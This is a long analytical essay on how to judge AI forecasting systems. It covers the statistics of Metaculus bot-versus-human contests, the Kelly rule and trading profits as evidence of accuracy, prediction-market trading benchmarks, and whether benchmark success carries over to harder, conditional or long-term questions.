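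A few surprising outcomes probably explain much of this variation. In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. If each side were equally likely to win a question, a split that uneven would occur in only about one season in a hundred, so the Pros seem to have been closer to the outcome more often.

Suppose the Pros give an event a 97% chance and the bots give it 92%. The Pros gain about 5 points if it happens and lose about 98 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 95%, both forecasts are off by about the same amount, and the Pros' average score is almost exactly zero even though they win 19 questions out of 20. One season may contain five such upsets and the next none. In a season with none, the average will be too favorable to whichever side was more confident, and the range around it will be too narrow.

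Metaculus checked for this problem in 2024 by comparing its usual formula with a bootstrap, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. The two methods gave similar ranges when a bot had answered about 30 or more questions, though the usual formula's were slightly wider. This is reassuring about ordinary outliers, but no method can correct for a rare upset that didn't occur in the sample.

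### When questions share an outcome

All these sample sizes are valid only if the questions are independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of the year. Most of the answers would be Yes if mpox spread widely and No if it didn't, so a forecaster who judged the spread correctly would do well on most of the 15 questions largely because of one insight.

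The 2024 method reduces the weight of such questions. In a group of *N* related questions, each gets a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. By this formula, the 15 mpox questions would count as 3.75, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship would count as about six. A question that Metaculus repeats gets a weight of one half the second time and one third the third time.

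The weighting formula is a reasonable convention, though Metaculus acknowledges that others would be reasonable too. The choice can change rankings considerably. In an interim 2024 table, weighting moved the GPT-4o bot from 13th to sixth, largely because three of its worst results were on questions about geomagnetic storms.

In recent seasons Metaculus has given every question in the comparison with the Pros a full weight of 1, though several questions in one season may depend on the same war, election or turn in the stock market. Random selection from a wide range of subjects should keep this overlap small but can't remove it. To the extent that questions overlap, the published ranges are too narrow.

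If questions come in groups of *m*, and the head-to-head scores within a group have a correlation of *r*, the number of questions required rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,660 questions become about 3,150. Two questions with the same outcome do not add to the number required if the bots and the Pros gave nearly the same forecasts on both. The number rises when the two sides disagree in the same direction across a whole subject, for instance if the bots are more sceptical than the Pros about every announced ceasefire.

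### Testing for equality

As with ForecastBench, failing to find a gap doesn't show that the two perform equally well. An equivalence test assumes a gap at least as large as some margin, and requires enough evidence to reject that assumption in both directions.

The researcher fixes the margin in advance, say 5 points either way, and checks whether the whole 90% range for the true gap falls inside it. The range is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each allowing a 5% chance of error.

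The last two seasons would have come out as follows:

| Season | Score | 90% range | Within 4 points? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.3 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −5.5 to 5.0 | No | No |
| Both, weighted equally | −0.8 | −3.8 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes |

The spring result passes at 5 points and the summer result doesn't, even though the summer score is closer to zero. Combining the seasons helps only if the true gap was the same in both, and it may not have been, because the bots had changed by summer.

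Any of these passes would be weak evidence, because the margin would have been chosen after the results were known. Metaculus would have to set the margin before a season begins.

A margin of 5 points is also rather generous. In spring the best and worst Pros differed by 6.7 points on average, so a margin of 5 would treat two forecasters as equal even if they were three quarters as far apart as the best and worst Pros. According to Metaculus, simple bots on new models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so 5 points is five or six months of progress. A margin of 2 would be more convincing. If the two sides really are equal, a test with that margin would need about 700 questions at spring's level of variation, or about 2,200 at summer's.

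That is still far fewer than 1,660 and 5,000, and a one-sided version needs even fewer. An organisation deciding whether to replace a team of experts with bots may only want to know that the bots aren't more than 2 points worse, not whether they're much better.

Alexander claims that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans. FutureEval's results fit the claim that they are equal, but don't fit easily with the claim that they are better, because the bot team has never finished ahead. De Neufville compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition matches, as opposed to stringent head-to-head contests. FutureEval is the closest thing to such a contest so far, and its last two seasons are compatible with either side leading by a few points.

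### Advantages on each side

The timetable may help the bots a little. In spring the Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes. As on ForecastBench, people who answered early and never updated had older news than the bots, here by up to three days. Pros could update just before the deadline, so the size of this advantage depends on how often they did. The long window also gave the Pros time to think and argue, which bots that finish their research in minutes don't need.

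The Pros, unlike the bots, can discuss each question in its comments. When Metaculus asked some of the Pros in 2025 what had improved their forecasts, they said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's methods had helped more than AI tools. A team of ten bots that could read and criticise one another's reasoning might do better than the present team, but the contest doesn't test this.

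Developers can improve their bots during the season, for example by switching to a new model on the day of its release. This is fair in that people also learn during a season, but it means a bot's score can't be attributed to any one version. Metaculus leaves its own bots unchanged for the whole season, so they are better for comparing models.

On numeric questions, Metaculus' software rejects any forecast that puts almost no probability inside the permitted range, which favours bots by sparing them their very worst scores. Metaculus regards the two sides as being on an equal footing because people can't enter such a forecast on the website either. But a Pro is very unlikely to make a mistake like confusing millions with billions, and if a bot made that mistake in real use, someone would read the answer.

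The other quirk involves questions that can only resolve to a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Metaculus first set up the Airbus question with a continuous scale, and some developers noticed that their bots could move all the probability from the decimals to the whole numbers. If half the values on a scale are impossible, this doubles the probability of the right answer and adds about 69 points without any better knowledge of aircraft. People have to draw their forecasts by hand and can't easily make a distribution with so many spikes.

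When Metaculus finds such questions, it converts them to a format that allows only the possible values, which removes the advantage. If it missed one and every bot on the team used the trick, the team's average over 99 questions would rise by 0.7 points, more than half of the spring gap. The real effect should be much smaller, because the team averages ten distributions and perhaps only one or two bots would use the trick.

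The Pros can also use AI. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Those people weren't elite forecasters, so the Pros may gain less, but today's assistants are far better.

FutureEval therefore compares bots with experts who may have AI help, and a close result against them is more impressive than one against people working alone. The bots may already beat unaided Pros by a wide margin. The Pros' use of AI could also make the contest look closer. If a Pro starts from a model's estimate and the bots run the same model, the two forecasts will be similar and the score will be near zero, even if the Pro would have done much better or worse than the bots when working alone.

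## Does profit show that an AI forecasts better than the market?

Metaculus scores its bot team against the Pros by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With the market price in place of the Pros' probability, the same quantity determines how fast a bettor's money grows, so under ideal conditions profit measures accuracy. But real markets have fees and limited room for large bets, and some ways of making money in them don't involve forecasting the event.

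### How accuracy becomes money

The Kelly rule, a formula from the 1950s, gives the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs *m*, and the bettor believes that the probability is *f*, which is higher than *m*. The rule is to stake this share of all the bettor's money:

(*f* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

If the event happens, the bettor has *f* ÷ *m* times as much money as before. If it doesn't, they have (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m*) times as much. When *f* is lower than *m*, the bettor backs the opposite outcome, and the same formulas apply.

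The natural logarithm of *f* ÷ *m* is ln *f* − ln *m*, which is the bettor's logarithmic score minus the market's. These differences add up over a series of bets, so without fees or limits, the logarithm of the total growth equals the bettor's total lead in logarithmic score.

Even a small advantage in accuracy would be very profitable. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, predicts that an AI's Brier advantage over busy Polymarket markets would be only about 0.01 to 0.03. But someone who knows that an event has a 60% chance when its price is 50 cents has an advantage of 0.01. If they had that same edge on every bet and sized their bets by the Kelly criterion, they would double their money in about 35 bets.

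The rule punishes overconfidence, however. In an earlier example, the price was 0.60, the AI said 0.80 and the true probability was 0.68. A long series of such bets would turn out as follows:

| Share of money staked on each bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|
| 50% (the Kelly rule with the AI's 0.80) | −2.6% |
| 25% | +1.3% |
| 20% (the Kelly rule with the true 0.68) | +1.4% |

The same forecast can lose money with one stake and make money with another. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar effect from a replay of past markets. Rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk materially improved the results even though the forecaster stayed the same, but the sample was modest.

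A trader could instead buy contracts in proportion to the gap between the AI's forecast and the price. The average profit would then be proportional to *B*, the average product of that gap and the market's error. *B* can be positive even when the AI is less accurate than the price, so a steady profit from trading on an AI's forecasts is good evidence that the AI adds information to the market price, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate than the price.

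### From $35 to $2 million

In July 2026, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that he had met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, identifies the founder as Theo Summer of Preseen, gives the final sum as roughly $1.9 million, and says the trading took place before the company existed. Agarwal's firm led an investment in Preseen, so he has a financial interest in the story.

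Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000, which has a natural logarithm of 10.95. If Summer followed the Kelly rule without costs, that was his total lead over the market in logarithmic score. A bettor who knew that events priced at 60 cents had a 68% chance would gain about 0.014 per bet and need about 800 bets to reach that total, or nearly four a day. A program could bet that often in markets that settle daily, but not in markets that take months to settle.

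Any one person is very unlikely to turn $35 into $2 million by luck alone. If every price had been exactly right, no betting strategy could have done it with a probability above 1 in 57,000, because fair bets leave a bettor with $35 on average. But Summer became known because he won, and many other people were betting too. Finance Magnates cites an analysis of 1.7 million Polymarket addresses. If that many people had each started with $35 and bet everything at fair prices until they went broke or reached $2 million, about 30 would have reached it.

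Few people bet like that, and Preseen's bots have also done well in Metaculus tournaments, where nobody can win by staking more. More plausibly, luck magnified a real advantage. If many bettors each made 200 of the bets in the table above, staking half their money each time, the typical bettor would lose more than 99% of their money, but about 0.5% would multiply theirs at least 57,000 times. Their AI's forecasts would have contained information missing from the market price, but would still have been less accurate than that price.

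The size of the gain is also weak evidence of how well the AI would do in busy markets. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Several records would help confirm the story and explain the profit:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Deposits and withdrawals for all his accounts | Whether the money really grew from $35 |
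| Every trade, with its time, price, size and fee | Whether a few large bets made most of the profit |
| Every order, including cancelled ones | Whether he earned money by offering prices to other traders |
| The AI's probability, saved before each trade | Whether the forecasts were more accurate than the price |
| The market price a few minutes after each trade | Whether the advantage was mainly speed |

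This calculation depends on how much he deposited in total. If he had put in $3,500, including earlier stakes he lost, the growth would be 571-fold and the chance of achieving it by luck would be at most 1 in 571.

Neither account of the story includes these records. Agarwal writes that Preseen's founders "published the receipts", but the public results he cites are from Metaculus tournaments. These results are evidence that Preseen can forecast, but not that Summer made $1.9 million.

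Even verified account records can leave the cause of a profit unclear. The Currency's *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*, a story from the Wall Street Journal, describes a former line cook who turned about $2,000 into nearly $8,000 on Kalshi by betting on snowfall. He then reached $41,000 by trading on sports with a strategy he developed with AI's help. The newspaper reviewed his account records, which support the gain but don't show how much the AI contributed.

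### FutureSearch's trades and stock portfolio

FutureSearch has published more than most companies. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the company's website lists hundreds of its prediction-market trades. He also says that the company's profitability "fluctuates wildly" because the sample is small, so the trades don't yet show whether it can beat the market.

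Moving the market price isn't evidence that an AI outperforms the crowd, because any large enough order moves the price in a thin market, whether or not the buyer is right. Schwarz suggests that an AI that moves the price at all is in effect claiming to outperform the crowd, and that may be what the trader is claiming.

The company's stock-market record is more impressive. On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch's AI forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500, according to its paper *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*. FutureSearch then built a paper portfolio (one without real money) that bet on the most undervalued shares and against the most overvalued. It balanced the bets within each industry so that a boom in technology shares, for example, wouldn't produce a profit by itself.

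By May 2026 the portfolio had an annualised alpha (the return not explained by the market's movements) of 21%. Its Sharpe ratio (the yearly return above cash, divided by volatility) was 3.1. Over nine months, a ratio that high means the gain was about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would be strong evidence if FutureSearch had tested only this portfolio.

But all the positions came from one method on one day. If the method favoured fast-growing companies within each industry, for example, and investors happened to favour them too, many of the bets would have paid off together. A paper portfolio may also leave out the costs of trading and of borrowing shares to bet against them. Schwarz himself says the result shows only that one method worked ten months earlier.

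FutureSearch published the stock rankings in August 2025, partly behind a paywall, so a subscriber who kept a copy could check the returns. Because the company no longer actively updates the tool, new forecasts won't extend this test.

### Profit without better forecasts

Schwarz says that the AIs making money on Polymarket mostly do so through arbitrage, market making or a head start on the news, not by predicting events better than other traders.

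Arbitrage exploits inconsistent prices. If one exchange sells Yes on an event for 45 cents and another sells No for 50, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and receive $1 whatever happens, provided both exchanges settle the question the same way. A market maker instead offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52. If traders accept both offers, the market maker earns four cents without forecasting the event.

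A fast bot can also buy from traders who haven't yet withdrawn offers that the news has made too cheap. For a few seconds its probability is better than the market price, but a slower trader with the same forecast would earn nothing. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge, within 300 seconds of breaking news, whether the price of Bitcoin would become more volatile.

Some trading strategies use only past prices. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed the buy and sell offers from four Kalshi episodes covering cryptocurrency, weather and sport. They report that careless trading can do badly because of costs and losing positions, but that in volatile episodes a simple program that bet on prices returning to their recent average could remain competitive.

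An AI can also earn more than a person who forecasts equally well. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find and analyse a mispriced market, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week.

### Good forecasts that don't pay

Researchers usually take the market's probability from the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, but a trader can't buy at that price. Suppose the best offers are to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52, and an AI correctly gives the event a 53% chance. The AI's forecast is three points more accurate than the midpoint, but buying the contract costs 52 cents, and a one-cent fee removes the remaining expected profit.

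A bigger advantage may be impossible to use if few people are trading. In February 2026, FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* simulated a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio using the offers actually available. The AI forecast 153 markets, and in 24 its forecast differed enough from the price for the simulation to take a position. Only eight of those positions filled completely, and about half the money stayed unused. The largest difference was on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The AI's forecast was 45% and the market price implied 6%, but only $60 worth of contracts were available at an acceptable price.

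A wrong price can also persist because the profit from correcting it takes too long to arrive. If a contract costs 90 cents and the event has a 95% chance of happening, the expected profit is 5.6%. If the contract takes two years to settle, that is only 2.7% a year, which may be less than the trader could earn on savings.

One Texas primary could largely determine whether FutureSearch's portfolio rises or falls, however good its other forecasts are. Four positions, holding nearly a third of the invested money, favoured Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico in that primary. This casts doubt on FutureSearch's claim that the portfolio will rise if its forecasts are better than the market's and fall if they are worse, with "no ambiguity". The company also screens out sports, cryptocurrency and markets where it fears insider information, so a profit wouldn't show that its AI could beat prices there.

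Betting on the AI's largest disagreements with the market creates another problem, because they are often the AI's worst mistakes. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a trading agent that ranked Kalshi contracts by their apparent profit. Its top-ranked bet was on Republicans winning both houses of Congress in 2026. The market price was 20%, but the agent's estimate was 52.9%, based on the false premise that Republicans had already won the elections. An AI could be more accurate than the market on average and still lose money if its owner bet only on forecasts like this one.

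The same author followed the agent's advice on another contract and made 60%, but rightly wrote that one trade proves nothing. He also repeats a report that an automated bot lost $100,000 when it detected Donald Trump saying "fake news" and bought the contract for the wrong week.

### What the trading benchmarks found

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measured accuracy and profit on the same live questions. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 Kalshi events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. All the models received the same news and market prices. For every contract, the researchers calculated the result of betting $1 on the side that the model's forecast made look cheaper:

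| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than the market but lost nearly six cents on the dollar. Its lead in Brier score is small compared with the ±0.006 uncertainty in each score. Someone who bets using the market's own probabilities has no reason to prefer either side, so the ten-cent loss in that row probably reflects trading costs and biases in the prices.

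Grok 4 came second among these models for accuracy but fourth for returns. The two rankings can differ because the AI bets $1 however far its forecast is from the price. Suppose a contract costs two cents, the AI forecasts 3% and the true chance is 1%. The AI's expected Brier score is only 0.0003 worse than the price's, but its $1 buys 50 contracts that together return 50 cents on average. The margins of error on the returns range from four to ten cents, so the order of the middle models could be luck.

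Yang and colleagues also found that some models were more accurate than the market long before an event resolved, while the market did better in the final hours. If that pattern holds, an AI's advantage is greatest when a trader has to wait longest to be paid.

Rankings by accuracy and by profit sometimes agree. Lightning Rod Labs reports in *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* that its own model beat the other language models it tested in August 2025 on Brier score, calibration and profit.

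Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi with real money. The models traded by themselves from 12 January to 9 March 2026, making 2,916 trades. All six lost money:

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Settled positions that made a profit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
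| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% |

GLM-4.7 lost the least, although it ranked only fourth by share of profitable positions. That share doesn't account for the prices paid, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The last column excludes most positions because the models usually sold before the market settled.

Costs probably explain part of the losses. The gap between buying and selling prices was often two to five cents, and the models couldn't leave an offer open and wait for someone to accept it. Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades. If those trades had averaged $100 each and lost 3% to costs, the costs would total about $2,660, slightly more than it actually lost. But Grok 4.1 Fast made only 129 trades and did worst, mainly through wrong bets on the weather.

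The evidence is weak for Zhang and colleagues' claim that systematic differences between the models, not luck, caused the spread in returns. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather, and related bets could win or lose together. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, and anyone who had stopped the experiment then could have reported a successful AI trader. Five days later it lost 9% within a few hours when several related positions settled against it.

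From 9 February the same models traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the markets, and lost an average of 1.1%. The paper contrasts this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. But the account values it reports imply an average Kalshi loss of about 11% between 14 February and 9 March, so the real difference is probably smaller. One model made no trades on Polymarket, and another made only 18.

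Four newer models traded for three days without real money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%. The simulation filled every order, even if nobody would have taken the other side, and three days are too few to judge either model. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current systems could earn.

The experiment also didn't compare the models' probabilities with the market's, so researchers can't separate the effects of poor forecasting from those of poor trading. A future version could record each model's probability before every decision, including decisions not to trade, along with the prices at which the model could have bought and sold. Researchers could then score the forecasts against the market and calculate how much of the profit or loss came from the choice of bets, their size and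 the cost of trading.

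## Does success on these questions carry over to other kinds?

Most of the settled positions in the Kalshi trading experiment were bets on the weather, so even a large profit would have been poor evidence of how well the models would forecast an election. Benchmark scores have the same limitation. They measure accuracy on one pool of questions, which indicates accuracy on other questions only if they are similar enough to those in the pool.

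### What the questions are about

Organisers favour questions that are easy to score, with a clear resolution rule and an early answer. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of the 6,402 questions in the original ForecastBench collection. About half came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and asked in a few fixed wordings whether violence in a particular place would increase. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 were about sport. Manifold's users write many questions about their own lives, such as whether they will go to the gym that day.

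The scored questions have short horizons too. ForecastBench's scores so far cover less than two and a half years, and its ten-year forecasts from July 2024 won't resolve until 2034. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus' contests between bots and Pros consist of short-term questions.

A narrow test can still measure a general skill. The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet contains unusually many dog breeds, but models trained on it learned features that were useful for other tasks. Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that success on forecasting benchmarks transfers in the same way, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it doesn't.

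### How easy questions hide differences on hard ones

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so traders consider them nearly settled. Mixing these with uncertain questions can hide a large difference in skill, as in this invented example:

| Average Brier score | 100 nearly settled questions | 100 uncertain questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.105 |
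| System B | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.105 |

The two systems tie overall, but B is clearly better on uncertain questions, which are the ones people would want help with. B does worse on nearly settled questions because its probabilities aren't extreme enough. If each nearly settled event has a 1% chance of happening, A's score is equivalent to answering 1% every time, and B's to answering 15%. B's developer could probably fix this with a simple recalibration, whereas A's developer would have to find a better way of judging uncertain events.

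Real entries differ in this way. *The copier line* grouped ForecastBench forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. The average entry's result against the market differed by 0.035 between the groups where the market was most and least certain, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, the difference was only 0.013. A leaderboard that reported each group separately would let readers see which entries do well on uncertain questions.

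The Brier score also gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows every rare outcome in advance but guesses 50% on the rest scores 0.125. Another forecaster gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, and scores about 0.099. The second ranks higher, although a government worried about coups or epidemics might much prefer the first. Under the logarithmic score, the two achievements would be nearly equal, with a gain of roughly 0.20 per rare-event question for the first forecaster and 0.22 per even-odds question for the second.

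### Winning a ranking without better judgement

Suppose a contest held before an evenly balanced election has 50 questions about policies, each with a 90% chance of happening under one candidate and a 10% chance under the other. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a candidate and answers as if that person had already won. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if the guess is right, which probably wins the contest, and 0.73 if it's wrong. The average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but a ranking based on a single contest rewards the gamble half the time.

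Some people deliberately choose answers to maximise their chance of winning a contest instead of the accuracy of each forecast. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted doing this. They doubt that current language models are consistent enough to follow such a strategy, but a bot can get the same benefit by accident. In a tournament with hundreds of bots, some will lean towards one party or predict that every ceasefire will fail, and the top places will tend to go to those whose leanings matched that season's outcomes.

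Adding more questions from the same months won't remove this problem, because their answers depend on the same few big events. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a system over several separate periods, starting from different forecast dates, so that no single election can decide all the results.

### Do market questions test judgement about unusual events?

The Forecasting Research Institute considered Cassi's lead on market questions significant because such questions often concern new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the Institute's own examples don't fit that description. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company calls them "dataset questions in market clothing" because sports databases and climate records can settle them. It says its clients ask about new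 geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data.

The complaint about subject matter has some support. In 2024, sport made up 27% of the questions from markets and forecasting sites in the original collection, compared with 23% for politics and security combined, though any one round can differ. But the complaint rests on a confusion between how a question resolves and how hard it is to forecast. An official table of votes settles an election, yet forecasting the winner takes more than looking up data. The climate question is a better example for Good Judgment, because a forecaster in mid-July can work out most of the answer from temperature records.

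The two sides disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the original ForecastBench paper, argues in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about. Nobody has yet run a large public test of AI systems against superforecasters on such questions. Good Judgment's client work involves questions like these, but the company hasn't published the scores.

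### Conditional and causal questions

Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they did something, such as how likely a recession would be if they raised tariffs. These are conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them around late 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional question.

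This is the most direct evidence against assuming that success transfers, but it is second-hand and includes no scores, and today's models are much stronger. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The Institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer within months.

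AI companies already sell conditional forecasts, which customers will find hard to check. If a system gives a 30% chance of recession with tariffs and 20% without, only one of those forecasts can be scored, because the government will either raise tariffs or not. The ten-point difference between them, which is what the government wanted to know, can't be scored at all.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. That forecast could be accurate because a weak economy helps them win, in which case voting for them would not hurt the economy. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* makes the same distinction and directs customers who control the condition to a separate tool for decisions.

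A forecaster could get closer to a causal answer by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for people but feasible for an AI. Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works.

The Institute is trying to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to observe the effect that an AI had to predict. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, but thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and the real world. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the gap carries over, but this is untested.

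### Long horizons and sudden changes

Errors that are too small to detect on short questions can matter greatly over longer periods. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a coup each month, and an AI estimates 1%. On a one-month question, the mistake adds just 0.0001 to the AI's expected Brier score, too little to detect with any realistic benchmark. Over five years, the true chance of at least one coup is 70%, while the AI's estimate implies 45%. The same mistake then adds 0.06, which is more than most of the disputed gaps between AI systems and people.

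Human forecasters' success may not carry over to long-term questions either, since organisers choose superforecasters for their records on questions that resolve fairly quickly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. An AI that matched them on short-term questions could therefore be better or worse than them over ten years, and the present results give little indication of which.

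AI systems may also forecast poorly when trends accelerate or break. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks* summarises a paper that tested models on simulated epidemics and on real data from finance and public health. More capable models gave worse ranges of possible outcomes where growth was explosive or conditions might suddenly change. PulseAugur's *Advanced LLMs show inverse scaling in forecasting, study finds* adds that the errors were concentrated at the high end, where models extended the growth too far. An epidemic, for example, may slow sharply once people start staying at home. The result suggests that a better average score needn't mean better forecasts of extremes, but it may not hold for current systems, since the only model family the summaries name is Llama-3.1, from 2024.

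### Forecasting AI itself

The clearest failure so far is on questions about AI progress. In summer 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Independent mathematicians verified the computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

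How such a question resolves can depend on its wording. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't seek the prize, so a question about whether the prize would be awarded for AI's work could resolve No even if one about whether AI would solve a problem should resolve Yes.

Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this miss alone wouldn't prove much, but it fits a pattern. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the benchmark results AI later achieved, and experts in the field had given 24.6%.

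*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more recent forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

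Todd finds that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. So among people, skill at one kind of forecasting didn't fully carry over to another. However, the misses aren't independent, because they all reflect one mistake about the speed of progress. And most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic growth and employment by now.

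Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasting AI is a special problem. One way to test this is to see whether forecasters correct their errors. Todd says his forecasts improved after he adjusted for the faster trend at the end of 2025. If the leading AI systems still underestimate progress in 2027, after so many misses in the same direction, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason.

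### Is most of the remaining error irreducible?

Even perfect judgement can't remove all forecasting error. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the lowest possible error on geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform such people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They think chess is different because speed gives machines a large advantage there.

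They claim that the second term in the formula for the expected Brier score, *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², is already small for good human forecasters. But nobody can observe *q*, the true chance, and it depends on what a forecaster could know. The night before an invasion, a general may be certain of it while the public sees even odds. An AI that reads local news in forty languages could have a lower minimum expected score than ten people who read three, even if its judgement were no better.

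Some events can't be predicted by either AI or people, which critics of AI forecasting sometimes overlook. An expert at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that AI can't predict the reckless tackle that ends a star player's season. Human forecasters can't either, so such events are a reason to expect AI and humans to tie.

Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) discusses evidence from Daniel Reeves that there is a limit to how accurate forecasts can get. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for American football, and 6% smaller for film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches unpredictable. But Reeves and his co-authors had checked games between strong and weak teams, and the markets'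 advantage was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points compared with the model's 13.5.

Alexander also argues that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. Always guessing 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The best forecasters improve on that by about 0.13 on Metaculus, compared with 0.04 in the sports data. This shows that a limit on accuracy taken from sport doesn't apply to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how close people are to the limit for geopolitics. The Pros still have an error of about 0.12, and the dispute is over how much of that they could avoid. Much of the 0.13 may also come from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

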